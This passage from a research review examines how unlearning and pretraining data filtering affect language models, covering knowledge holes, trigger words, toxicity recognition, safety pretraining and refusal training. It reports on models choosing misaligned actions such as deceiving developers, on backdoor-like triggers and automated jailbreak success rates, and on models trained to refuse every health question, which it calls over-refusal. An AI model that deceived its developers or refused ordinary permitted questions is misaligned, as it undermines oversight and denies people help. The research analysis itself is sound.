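| Gradient ascent, with irrelevant replies to harmful prompts | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.2% |
| NPO, with ordinary training on harmless text | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.6% |

The original models scored 1 on none of the keyword questions and on at most 1% of the searched ones.

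The 98.7% represents 74 of 75 questions. The search program was designed to find questions that drew gibberish, and Ko and colleagues kept only those that earned the top score, so a very high figure was almost guaranteed. It shows that a search can find such questions, but not how often a user would come across one in ordinary use.

The keyword questions are a fairer test because nobody picked them for being questions the model fails. They are still close to the forgotten material, and only 105 of them passed the filter for RMU. But a model that loses one point on MMLU and fails almost half of these questions has a serious fault that MMLU doesn't detect.

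Much of the damage came late in training. Partway through one gradient-ascent run, the model still answered 4% of the harmful prompts harmfully, and fewer than 1% of its answers to keyword questions scored 1. By the time the harmful answers had reached zero, 38.5% of its answers to keyword questions scored 1. A developer who could tolerate a few harmful answers might therefore avoid most of this damage by stopping earlier, although a search for holes still succeeded at that stage.

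Ko and colleagues tried to repair this model by training it on the questions it had failed. Its answers improved, but it also started giving harmful answers again, to 10% of the harmful prompts after one version of the repair and 90% after another. New searches also found more questions that the model failed, though far fewer after the second version, which had undone most of the unlearning.

They then tried to prevent the holes by adding 700 of the test questions, including 600 found by the search, to the retain set and unlearning the original model again. This kept harmful answers at zero, but the average score on those 600 questions rose only from 1.1 to 2.2 out of 10. A new search found another set of questions on which 87% of the answers scored 1. After two more rounds, the figure was 92%.

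This is probably because a retain set protects only the questions in it and others like them. Unlearning still has to change weights that many subjects share, so the damage moves to whatever the retain set leaves out. The experiment's design may have made this worse, because the researchers kept the retain set at 817 examples and had to drop 700 of the original ones to make room for the test questions.

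### When a harmless question contains a forgotten word

*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that shares its name with the unlearning method described earlier, gives the example of someone who asks whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is botulinum toxin, a medicine that could also be used as a biological weapon. It is unclear whether a model that has unlearned information about bioweapons should answer, though the patient would want it to.

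To test the effect of single words, Hu and colleagues replaced one wrong option in multiple-choice questions from MMLU with a term from the forgotten text. For example, an algebra question might have a virology term among its numerical options. The right answer stayed the same, but the RMU model's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%. The accuracy of the gradient-ascent and NPO models hardly changed, possibly because their training had made the forgotten terms so improbable that they were easy to rule out.

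Those methods did no better when the researchers joined a harmless question to a forgotten one. The replies contained less than half as much of the original model's answer to the harmless question as when that question was asked alone. Hu and colleagues don't report the original model's score on the joined questions, so some of this loss may come from having to answer two questions at once.

A model can react to the exact spelling of a word, even in a question unrelated to the forgotten topic. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a small Llama model forget the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, using training data in which the word "Challenger" appeared only in connection with the disaster. They then asked ten questions that contained the word but were unrelated to the disaster, such as which American company makes the Challenger car. The version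 trained with the unlearning method RMU answered all ten with gibberish. When they wrote "challenger" with a small c, it gave plausible answers and correctly named Dodge as the carmaker.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model during training. Under RMU, the model learns to connect individual words from the forbidden text with the arbitrary point that training aims for. A harmless question containing one of these words can then set off the same disruption.

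In Dang and colleagues' analysis, a forgotten word shifts the model's internal state by a small random amount ε. This changes the output by roughly J·ε, where J measures how sensitive the output is to that state. To counter this, they add random noise to the model's representations of harmless text during unlearning, which trains it to tolerate such shifts. They report that this makes unlearned models considerably more robust without bringing the forgotten knowledge back.

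This kind of trigger would be particularly bad for warnings, because someone worried about a chemical or disease will nearly always name it, and the name is probably common in the forgotten text.

### Evidence about safety advice

No published study appears to have tested directly whether unlearned models still give warnings. A direct test would describe a situation without mentioning the hazard, as the bathroom floor question does, and check whether the model named the danger and gave sound advice. For models trained on filtered text, the closest evidence is about medical answers, which a later section covers.

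The closest evidence for unlearned models is a few of the failed answers that Ko and colleagues print. Asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, one model repeated the word "here". Another answered a question about disposing of dangerous chemicals with a remark about the history of the word "India". A third began to define a lethal dose, then lapsed into repeated characters. Someone's safety could depend on the answers to such questions, but these are selected examples and don't show how often the models fail. Fluent but unsafe advice would be more dangerous than gibberish, which is easy to notice, and the published scores don't show how often the models gave such advice.

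Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, offer a broader but less direct measurement. They built 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples around 68 subjects, including cybersecurity, fraud and chemical synthesis. The harmless examples lean towards defensive and educational uses, which brings them fairly close to warnings. The researchers trained models on both halves, made them unlearn the harmful half, and calculated

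separation = helpfulness on harmless questions − harmfulness on harmful questions

On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU had the best separation of the four unlearning methods, at 0.31. A model trained to refuse the harmful prompts scored 0.43, and one trained only on the harmless half scored 0.62. The refusal-trained model had an advantage because its test prompts were similar to its training prompts. Still, the unlearned models clearly lost some helpful answers that they could have kept.

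The score of 0.62 shows that the model didn't need to see the harmful examples to give good answers. But the model still had everything Llama had learned about these subjects in pretraining, and its answers may have depended on that knowledge. Kale and Harris left out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so their results may not carry over to the domains where developers most want to use unlearning.

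### More precise removal

Supporters of unlearning can reply that much of the damage comes from crude methods and carelessly prepared training data, and results from 2026 partly support this.

Peleg and colleagues tested the effect of the training data. The questions closest to the forgotten disaster covered other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, and the original Llama model answered 44% of them correctly. After the researchers applied their method, JensUn++, with the narrow training set, the model answered none correctly. When they used the same method but added harmless questions that resembled the forbidden ones in subject, wording or form to the training set, the model answered 36% correctly and revealed none of the facts it was meant to forget.

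The team also made three models forget four topics one after another. Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points across all the harmless questions, but by 2.7 to 9.4 points on those closest to the forgotten topics.

The choice of test questions matters as much as the choice of training data. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which introduced the earlier version of this method, found that only 4.2% of replies to neighbouring questions were refusals or broken text. The rate ranged from 0.5% for questions about space missions to 9.0% for those close to the Cod Wars, a fishing dispute. But these questions came from the retain set or were paraphrases of questions in it, so training had protected the model's answers to them. When Peleg and colleagues applied the same method with their narrow data and asked new questions about the shuttle, the model answered none of those closest to the topic correctly.

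Other researchers have tried to control where in the model the changes fall. Ronchetti collects harmless questions that closely match the harmful ones and finds the main directions, V, in the activations they produce. The method then multiplies each weight change ΔW by

P = I − VVᵀ

The weight change has no effect on any activation h that lies entirely within those directions, because Ph is zero. On Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, the method reduced compliance with harmful requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, while accuracy on the matched harmless questions stayed at 100%. On Gemma-3-4B, another small model, compliance fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. A faster version of the method lowered Gemma's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by two points. Small drops like these would be expected where harmful and harmless questions use the same directions, because protecting the harmless questions then also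 protects the harmful ones.

Sondej and colleagues instead suppress the strongest directions in each update, so that the changes mainly affect specialised material. Their models stayed within 1 to 2 points of the originals on MMLU. This is encouraging, but Ko and colleagues' RMU model also lost only about a point, so we can't tell from the score whether Sondej and colleagues' newer method avoids knowledge holes.

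More precise methods should help most where a model can give a warning without knowing the dangerous procedures, and least where it can't, as with bleach and ammonia. They also depend on which harmless examples the developer chooses to protect. The developer could include warnings, but people often need one in a situation that nobody anticipated.

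## Does removing toxic text make a model worse at recognising toxicity?

Data filtering avoids the damage that unlearning does to related knowledge, because the model never learns the unwanted material. But a model that has never read something may fail to recognise it. Researchers first noticed this with toxic language, some years before O'Brien and colleagues filtered out dangerous biology.

Most of these studies define toxicity using Perspective API, a widely used classifier that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude or disrespectful enough to leave a discussion. Insults, threats and hate speech all count as toxic. Developers have long filtered such text out of pretraining data, and some still do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing "not safe for work" content from the training text of a new model. Developers filter this text so that the model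 writes less abuse, but a moderator may want the same model to spot abuse that people have written.

### How the worry began

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at the AI company DeepMind trained a model of 1.4 billion weights on C4, a large collection of web pages. They trained others on versions of C4 without the documents that the classifier Perspective scored as most toxic. The strictest filter left 22% of the documents. The researchers had each model continue toxic passages, 25 times per passage. The model trained on unfiltered data wrote at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the passages, and the model trained on the most heavily filtered data did so for 41%.

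Filtering also raised the model's prediction error by 34% on the most toxic documents, compared with 7% on the least toxic. Welbl and colleagues then trained a probe to detect toxicity in each model. The probe's F1 score, which reflects both how many toxic texts it catches and how many of the texts it flags are toxic, fell from 0.78 with the unfiltered model to 0.73 with the filtered one. They called the drop modest but noted that it could weaken methods in which a model checks its own output.

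Two years later, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) studied the effect more systematically in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, for which they pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each. They filtered C4 at several Perspective thresholds, where a lower threshold removes more text. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents.

To test recognition, the researchers gave each model extra training on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, then had it classify new ones. The score is roughly the chance, in per cent, that a model rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50. The table gives average changes in score relative to the model trained on all of C4. The last column gives the actual score on the hardest test, the fourth round of DynaHate, a hate-speech collection with examples designed to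 be difficult.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic output | Recognition | Hardest recognition test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (inverse filter) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | 85.7 |
| None | 100% | baseline | baseline | 84.2 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | 82.8 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | 81.9 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | 75.6 |

The inverse filter gave the best recognition on every test. The strictest ordinary filter halved toxic output but also reduced recognition the most, and nearly all of that loss was on DynaHate. On Toxigen, a collection of subtler statements about minority groups, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2, so the loss is not simply a failure to catch subtle abuse.

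The strictest filter also removed 39% of the training text, and a model might do worse just because it was trained on less. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A different filter, meant to remove badly written pages, discarded more than half of C4, yet toxicity recognition improved by 1.8%. This isn't a perfect control, because the remaining text was probably better to learn from.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a cleaner control on small models, though it measured social bias and general performance, not recognition of toxicity. Removing toxic sentences from the training text reduced bias and slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance just as much but didn't reduce bias as much. This suggests that the extra reduction in bias came from losing toxic text, while the drop in performance came from losing text of any kind.

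Longpre and colleagues advised developers to preserve a model's ability to recognise toxic text during pretraining and to reduce toxic output by other means afterwards. Their results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were small even then, and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat the runs. They also trained each model for the classification tests, whereas a moderator today would probably ask a chatbot. They suspected that the results would carry over to that use but couldn't show it.

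### Adding toxic text on purpose

If later training can suppress toxic output, a developer might do better to include some toxic text in the pretraining data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. (Their first author is not the Li of the WMDP benchmark.) They expected toxic text to make a newly pretrained model more toxic, but also to give it a clearer concept of toxicity that later training could target.

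Their reasoning starts from the point that Ronchetti made about unlearning, that a model stores more features, or concepts, than it has dimensions. If each feature is a direction in the space of the model's activations, the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

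Each v is a vector of length one. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another feature.

When features overlap, or are entangled, a change aimed at one also affects the others. Forgetting spreads for the same reason. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for informal speech, for example, suppressing toxicity will change how casually the model writes as well as how abusively.

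Li and colleagues suspected that rare features end up more entangled than common ones, and tested this on a toy model. The model had a four-dimensional internal state and learned sequences from three simple random processes, which together produced 12 features. The lowest possible entanglement for 12 features in four dimensions is about 0.43, but the model's features averaged around 0.8. When the researchers cut the data from one process, its features became more entangled than the rest. As they restored the data, the entanglement of those features fell towards the average.

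The toy model shows that frequency can affect entanglement, but it contains nothing like toxicity. For a more realistic test, the researchers pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They trained every version on the same amount of clean text, from C4, and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, in proportions from 0% to 25%.

The model got steadily better at recognising toxic text as the share of 4chan text in its training data rose. The researchers showed it four examples and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a new text was toxic, so the result doesn't depend on special training, as Longpre and colleagues' result did. General knowledge hardly changed, with MMLU scores ranging from 31.2% to 32.8% among versions trained on the same total amount of text.

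The team also trained a probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, a small but statistically clear difference. More heads also reached high accuracy, which was more useful because the main suppression method acts only on the most accurate heads.

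That method is steering, which shifts the activations in each of 30 heads away from toxicity while the model writes, along the direction that separates toxic from harmless text in that head. The table compares steering with other treatments for the clean model and the one trained with 10% 4chan text. The toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, are Perspective's ratings of what the models wrote in response to Toxigen prompts. Language loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

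| Treatment | Toxicity, clean model | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Language loss, clean model | Language loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

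Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering cut its toxicity to less than half the clean model's, at almost the same language loss.

The benefit was much smaller under supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Fine-tuning cut the 4chan model's toxicity by about 12 points but barely changed the clean model's, leaving the 4chan model only slightly less toxic than the clean one. Under preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers, the two models differed by more than 11 points. This result is probably the most relevant to developers, since preference training is a standard part of post-training.

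When toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, although they stayed less toxic than the clean model. With preference training, the toxicity score was 26.9 at 15% toxic text and 29.3 at 20%. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right proportion by experiment, and don't offer 10% as a general rule.

The entanglement explanation fits these results only partly. If 4chan text had given toxicity a less entangled direction, steering should have done less damage to the model's other abilities. But strong steering raised the language loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model and by only 0.28 in the clean one. The same nominal strength may push one model harder than the other, so it is fairer to compare them at similar losses. At medium strength, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 and a toxicity score of 8.2, well below the clean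 model's 19.8 at a loss of 2.88. On a second set of prompts, Real Toxicity Prompts, the 4chan model lost this advantage at the same two settings, scoring 14.3 against 13.3. Under weak steering it still scored lower, at 20.1 against 24.8.

The study's closest test of refusals used an automated jailbreak on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the steered models is 15 requests, and strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's language more than the clean model's, so the result is weak evidence that training on toxic text makes a model harder to attack.

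### Rewriting harmful text with an explanation

A developer can also rewrite a harmful document so that it treats the same subject differently. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web documents from 0 to 5 for harm, which included fraud, hacking and physical danger as well as toxicity. They then had a language model rewrite the documents that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining what was harmful.

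One of their examples is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The original is a blunt caption and some website clutter. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains what lynching was and how it was connected to racism. A filter would have removed the page and the history in it. Training on the original would have taught a model that such postcards were popular souvenirs, with no hint that anything was wrong.

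The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures of text and gave them the same post-training, which included examples of refusals. They then trained each model briefly on school mathematics problems. Such harmless extra training often weakens a model's refusals, so it tests how well the safety training lasts. Finally, they measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

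| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on the most harmful documents | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such requests are wrong | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model somewhat less safe than no filtering. Adding the rewritten documents made it safer than the unfiltered model, and the refusals and moral lessons each improved safety further. The filtered model averaged 42.7% on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on ordinary text, so lower general ability doesn't explain why it was less safe.

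In another version, the researchers left harmful text in the pretraining data, so the model learned from it directly, but they inserted a warning tag at random points in that text. While the model wrote, a program discarded continuations that were likely to lead to the tag. Together with the rewritten text, refusals and lessons, this brought the success rate down to about 8%.

Maini and colleagues argue that the filtered model did badly because it had never seen unsafe patterns and so couldn't learn how to respond to them. That is plausible, but they measured whether the model complied with harmful requests, not whether it recognised them. A model may identify a request as harmful and comply anyway, as in the informed compliance described earlier. The five-point rise also comes from only one comparison. They didn't train a model on the same amount of rewritten *harmless* text, so some of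 the later improvement may come from the rewriting style rather than the explanations of harm.

A follow-up by much of the same team, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct evidence about recognition. The team trained models on safe text and added the rewritten documents and refusals from the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. Before any post-training, and with ordinary sampling, the model trained without the added material was the most likely to continue a harmful prompt. Probes also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in models given the added material earlier, but the effect was slight unless the training text included warning tags.

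However, none of the four models had read ordinary unfiltered web text. Sam and colleagues therefore show that filtering alone is worse than filtering and then adding explanations, but not that it is worse than leaving the harmful text in place. The main evidence that filtering is worse than leaving the text in place is still the earlier five-point difference.

The explanation may matter more than the rewriting. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites toxic text to remove the toxicity but keep the meaning, and reports much less toxic output with little effect on other abilities. But a model that has read only polite versions of insults may be as unfamiliar with real ones as a model trained on data with the insults deleted. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* also tried a similar method, and bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting model had added its own biases to the text.

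### How far the results carry

All of these models are far smaller than today's leading systems, and Li and colleagues' versions of Olmo were trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens. A larger model might learn to recognise toxicity from the few examples that get past a filter, or from news reports and novels that describe abuse. It might also have room to store rare features with less overlap. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on toxicity at the scale of a leading commercial model.

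The most similar larger study varied text about AI systems rather than toxic text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of this text, then asked them to choose between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving their developers. Before post-training, the model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI reduced this to 31%, and adding invented documents about misbehaving AI raised it to 51%.

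After post-training, the model that had read the extra bad examples behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues described. But a model that had read invented documents about well-behaved AI did better still. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Some other ways of adding bad examples left the model worse even after post-training.

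The toxicity scores are another weakness. Longpre and colleagues relied on Perspective to judge what their models wrote, as did Li and colleagues. When Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate such text, the average human and automatic ratings moved in the same direction. But after a model had been strongly detoxified, most of the passages that Perspective still rated as very toxic didn't seem toxic to people. Among the most heavily filtered model's passages that Perspective scored above 0.5, about 30% contained the word "gay". The large gap between Li and colleagues' steered models would be more convincing with human ratings. Their recognition results are more reliable because those tests used human labels.

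A filter based on Perspective makes the same mistakes, so it removes harmless text about minorities along with the abuse. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering damaged their models' predictions more for text about women and ethnic minorities, and for tweets in African-American English. This could partly explain why recognition suffers, since a model needs both harmless and hateful sentences about gay people to learn the difference, and the filter removes some of each. These studies don't separate the effect of losing harmless text from that of losing hateful text, and a more accurate filter might do less harm to recognition.

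4chan is also not typical of the toxic text a developer would have to decide about. Li and colleagues chose it as an extreme, to get a sharp contrast with C4. It is dense with abuse and has its own slang, which may make toxicity unusually easy for a model to recognise. Ordinary toxic text is more mixed. In the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, Longpre and colleagues found that books contained the most profanity and sexual content but also some of the best writing. The Olmo experiments tested only the effect of making 4chan a tenth of the training set. They did not test keeping novels that contain abusive dialogue, which is a very different decision.

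Most of this evidence also concerns offensive language. A model can learn to recognise offensive language from examples that give nobody a dangerous new ability. The case for keeping harmful text in training data may be weaker for scientific knowledge, because text that teaches a model to recognise a hazard may also teach it how to create one.

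## Can a model that never learned a topic be taught to refuse it?

A developer who filters a science out of the training text still has to decide how the model should respond to questions about it. For a dangerous subject, the obvious choice is to use post-training to teach the model to refuse. The toxicity studies suggest that this could work poorly, because a model may need to have read harmful material to respond to it properly. Wu (2021) raised this idea early on in *Filtering vs finetuning*, a post about training an anti-racist language model.

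In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested the idea on factual knowledge. They removed medical content from the pretraining text of small language models, then trained the models to refuse questions about health. One of the filtered models learned to refuse these questions better than a model trained on the unfiltered text. However, the models had to refuse the whole subject, which is easier than refusing only the dangerous questions within it.

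### Three ways to filter out medicine

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, while small models can learn some medicine. They wanted the models to keep their knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. Their definition of medicine covered symptoms, treatments, drugs, physiology and virology, but not public health, mental illness, pregnancy or childcare. They trained all the models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

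Document filtering discards every page that a classifier judges to be medical. This wastes data, because only about half of the tokens on the discarded pages were medical. It also leaves medical text in the training data, because the classifier flagged only 18% of pages, while roughly 77% of all pages contained at least one medical token.

Token filtering uses a second classifier to score each token based on the words on both sides of it, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. Rathi and Radford treated the medical tokens in one of two ways. In loss masking, the tokens stay in the text but training ignores the model's predictions of them, so the model reads them as context but isn't trained to produce them. Token removal also masks the loss, but it replaces each medical token with a placeholder so that the model never sees the word.

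Suppose a page about preserving vegetables mentions that badly sealed jars can cause botulism. Document filtering would probably keep the whole page. Loss masking would leave the word "botulism" in the model's input but wouldn't train the model to predict it. Token removal would replace the word with a blank.

The token classifier disagreed with its reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and the labels themselves contained mistakes. Even so, in tests of filters of varying strictness on models with 521 million weights, token filtering reduced performance on biology less than document filtering did for the same drop in performance on medicine.

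### What the filtered models no longer knew

Rathi and Radford express the loss of medical ability as a slowdown in training:

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

The slowdown is C_filtered divided by C_unfiltered, where C_filtered is the computing power used to train the filtered model and C_unfiltered is the computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was around 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. An unfiltered model would therefore need less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power to match the token-removal model on medical text. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

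This measure may overstate how well loss masking works, because loss masking acts directly on the prediction of medical words. The researchers therefore also tested their largest models on two sets of medical exam questions, one Indian and one American. The filtered models scored close to chance on both. Their scores in other subjects hardly changed, except that biology scores fell slightly after token filtering.

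The researchers also trained these models to chat and gave them questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of medical questions that people commonly type into search engines. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer was factually correct, relevant and in fluent English. The paper reports the results inconsistently. In its text, token filtering made the answers 10 times less correct and 4 times less relevant and coherent, but in the chart's caption, correctness fell by up to 20 times, and relevance and coherence by 3 times. The two figures for correctness might be compatible, because of the "up to", if they describe different versions of token filtering, but that doesn't explain the different figures for relevance and coherence.

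The safest reading is that correct answers became at least ten times rarer. Useful answers may have been even rarer, because the judge could mark a true statement as correct even if it didn't answer the question. Document filtering had a smaller effect.

The paper prints answers to five randomly chosen questions. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly answered that they get it from food contaminated with the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum*. The model trained with loss masking answered "bullying, peer pressure, and social media". The model trained with token removal described botulism as the formation of a larger cell, then repeated the phrase "cell division" over and over.

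Nobody is likely to act on those two answers, but the model trained with document filtering made mistakes that are harder to spot. It described diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, as a rare disorder in which the pancreas makes too little insulin and blood sugar falls too low. A patient could easily believe this. None of the 15 printed answers from filtered models includes an admission of ignorance, so on this small sample, filtering makes a model no more honest about a subject it lacks than unlearning does.

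Other groups have since confirmed that filtering removes ability and that its effect grows with model size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of up to 5 billion weights without text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. The performance gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the missing subjects and stayed small on the rest. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found a similar trend in models trained on protein sequences with viral proteins removed. They could restore the lost performance of even their largest model for about $80 of computing time.

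Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical set-up with models of up to about a billion weights. Relative to an unfiltered model, token removal raised the error roughly twice as much as document filtering did, on biology questions as well as medical ones. Token removal was therefore the stronger filter here but, unlike in Rathi and Radford's results, not clearly the more selective one. The two filters removed different amounts of text in most of these runs, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

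In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) offer an explanation for the effect of scale. A model learns part of a missing skill from the rest of its training text, but the gap between it and a model that also has examples of the skill widens as both improve. General progress also means that the model needs less training to learn the skill once the examples are restored. A large filtered model may therefore trail its unfiltered counterpart by more than a small one does, yet need proportionally less extra training to catch up.

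### Training the models to refuse

None of these later studies tested refusals, so the only evidence comes from Rathi and Radford's experiment. O'Brien and colleagues filtered larger models but didn't train them to follow instructions, so we can't tell from those models how well a filtered chatbot would learn to refuse.

The researchers took their chat-trained models with 1.8 billion weights and trained them further to refuse questions from HealthSearchQA in one sentence and to respond normally to requests from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. They then tested the models on new requests from both collections and used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify the refusals. They repeated the training with three random seeds. In a variant of the experiment, the models refused with a single special token instead of a sentence.

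| Filter | Refusals of new health questions | Refusals of new ordinary requests | Variant with a single refusal token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable rise | Far more health refusals than the unfiltered model |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable rise | About the same as the unfiltered model |
| Document filtering | Only slightly above its rate for ordinary requests | Nearly as frequent as for health questions | Slightly fewer health refusals than the unfiltered model, and few ordinary ones |

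The model that knew the least medicine learned the rule best, the opposite of what we would expect from the toxicity studies. But the unfiltered model was a weak baseline. A refusal rate can't exceed 100%, so if token removal doubled it, the unfiltered model was refusing no more than about half of the health questions. With more training it could presumably have learned to refuse nearly all of them. The experiment shows that token removal made the rule easier to learn from the same amount of training, not that a knowledgeable model can't learn it.

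The poor result for document filtering is less certain. The model largely stopped refusing ordinary requests when it only had to produce one token. It could evidently distinguish them from requests it should refuse, at least in that format, and the problem may have come from learning to write refusals in prose. The cause matters to developers because most work on filtering dangerous knowledge has removed whole documents.

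Rathi and Radford suggest that after token filtering, a model can tell words it has trained on from words it hasn't. To a model that has only seen blanks in place of medical words, "botulism" is almost a new string of characters, while the words of an ordinary request are familiar. Refusal training then only has to teach the model to refuse when it sees unfamiliar words. This would also explain why loss masking gave no advantage over the unfiltered model, since with loss masking the model still sees the medical words. Toxicity is different because abusive sentences consist largely of common words, which a model will have seen in harmless sentences even if a filter removed the abuse.

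On this explanation, the model refuses because it lacks knowledge, not because it recognizes danger. Rathi and Radford accept this, and argue that a model only needs to refuse when it doesn't have an answer. That is enough to keep it from making up medical advice. But Son and colleagues' probes could detect refusals for lack of knowledge and did little better than chance on safety refusals, which is a reason to doubt that learning the first kind of refusal teaches a model the second.

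A model that refuses whatever is unfamiliar could also refuse harmless questions, such as one about a rare musical instrument or a small town it had read little about. Rathi and Radford's ordinary requests might not have exposed this problem. A fairer test would be to remove a second, harmless subject from the pretraining text, train the model to refuse only medicine, and then check whether it also refused the harmless subject.

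The model could also make the opposite error and answer a health question it should refuse. The health questions in the printed examples all name a disease, but people often describe a problem in everyday words. If the model relies on unfamiliar vocabulary to decide when to refuse, it may not refuse a question about a stiff neck and a bad headache. The published results don't separate questions like this from ones that contain technical terms.

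### Recognising a subject and telling questions within it apart

Rathi and Radford used probes to test whether their models could recognise medical text, and whether they could tell one branch of medicine from another.

The first test used probes trained on each model's activations to classify tokens as medical or non-medical, with about two million labelled tokens. Probes on the filtered models did only marginally worse than probes on the unfiltered ones. The gap was largest for the smallest models trained with token filtering, and it closed as the models grew. A model evidently doesn't need to be trained on medical text to represent it differently from other text.

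In the second test, the probe had to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers on medRxiv, a website where medical researchers post early versions of their papers. The models trained with token filtering did much worse than the unfiltered model at this, but about as well at telling either subject from non-medical text. This is what we would expect if the filtered models had learned to detect unfamiliar words, because the technical terms of both subjects are unfamiliar to them.

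The paper's main text attributes this weakness to filtering in general, but its detailed results show it only for token filtering. Document filtering left the models about as good as the unfiltered one at separating the two subjects, perhaps because so many fragments of medical text remain on pages that the filter keeps. If that holds up, developers face a tradeoff, because token filtering produced the best refusals of the whole subject but also did the most damage to distinctions within it.

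This finding may not hold up, because the second test covered only the smallest models, with 61 million weights, and only one pair of subjects. The gap in the first test closed with scale, so the gap in the second might too. The refusal experiment used models about 30 times larger, and nobody has reported how well those models separate one branch of medicine from another.

One of Marosi and Antal's chess experiments found roughly the reverse weakness, in a model that could rank sensible replies to a threat but often failed to respond to it. They trained the model on complete games but ignored its predictions whenever a player was in check, which amounts to loss masking. When the king was in check, the model put about half of its probability on moves that would have been legal only if the king were safe, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. But where several legal replies existed,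 the one it rated most likely matched the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the normal model.

When Marosi and Antal restored the missing training signal, the model quickly shifted much of its probability away from moves that ignored the check, but its ranking of the legal replies stayed the same. Brief training can evidently teach a model to react to a kind of situation without improving its judgment in that situation. Chess moves are only distantly analogous to refusals, but Rathi and Radford's refusal training may have had a similar effect.

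### What the refusal test left out

Rathi and Radford's models had to refuse every health question. Most were questions a good chatbot should answer, such as whether doctors can cure lung cancer or how to tell a cold from Covid. The researchers were simulating a developer who has removed dangerous biology and wants the model to decline questions about it, so refusing everything counted as success. A deployed model that did this would be over-refusing on a large scale.

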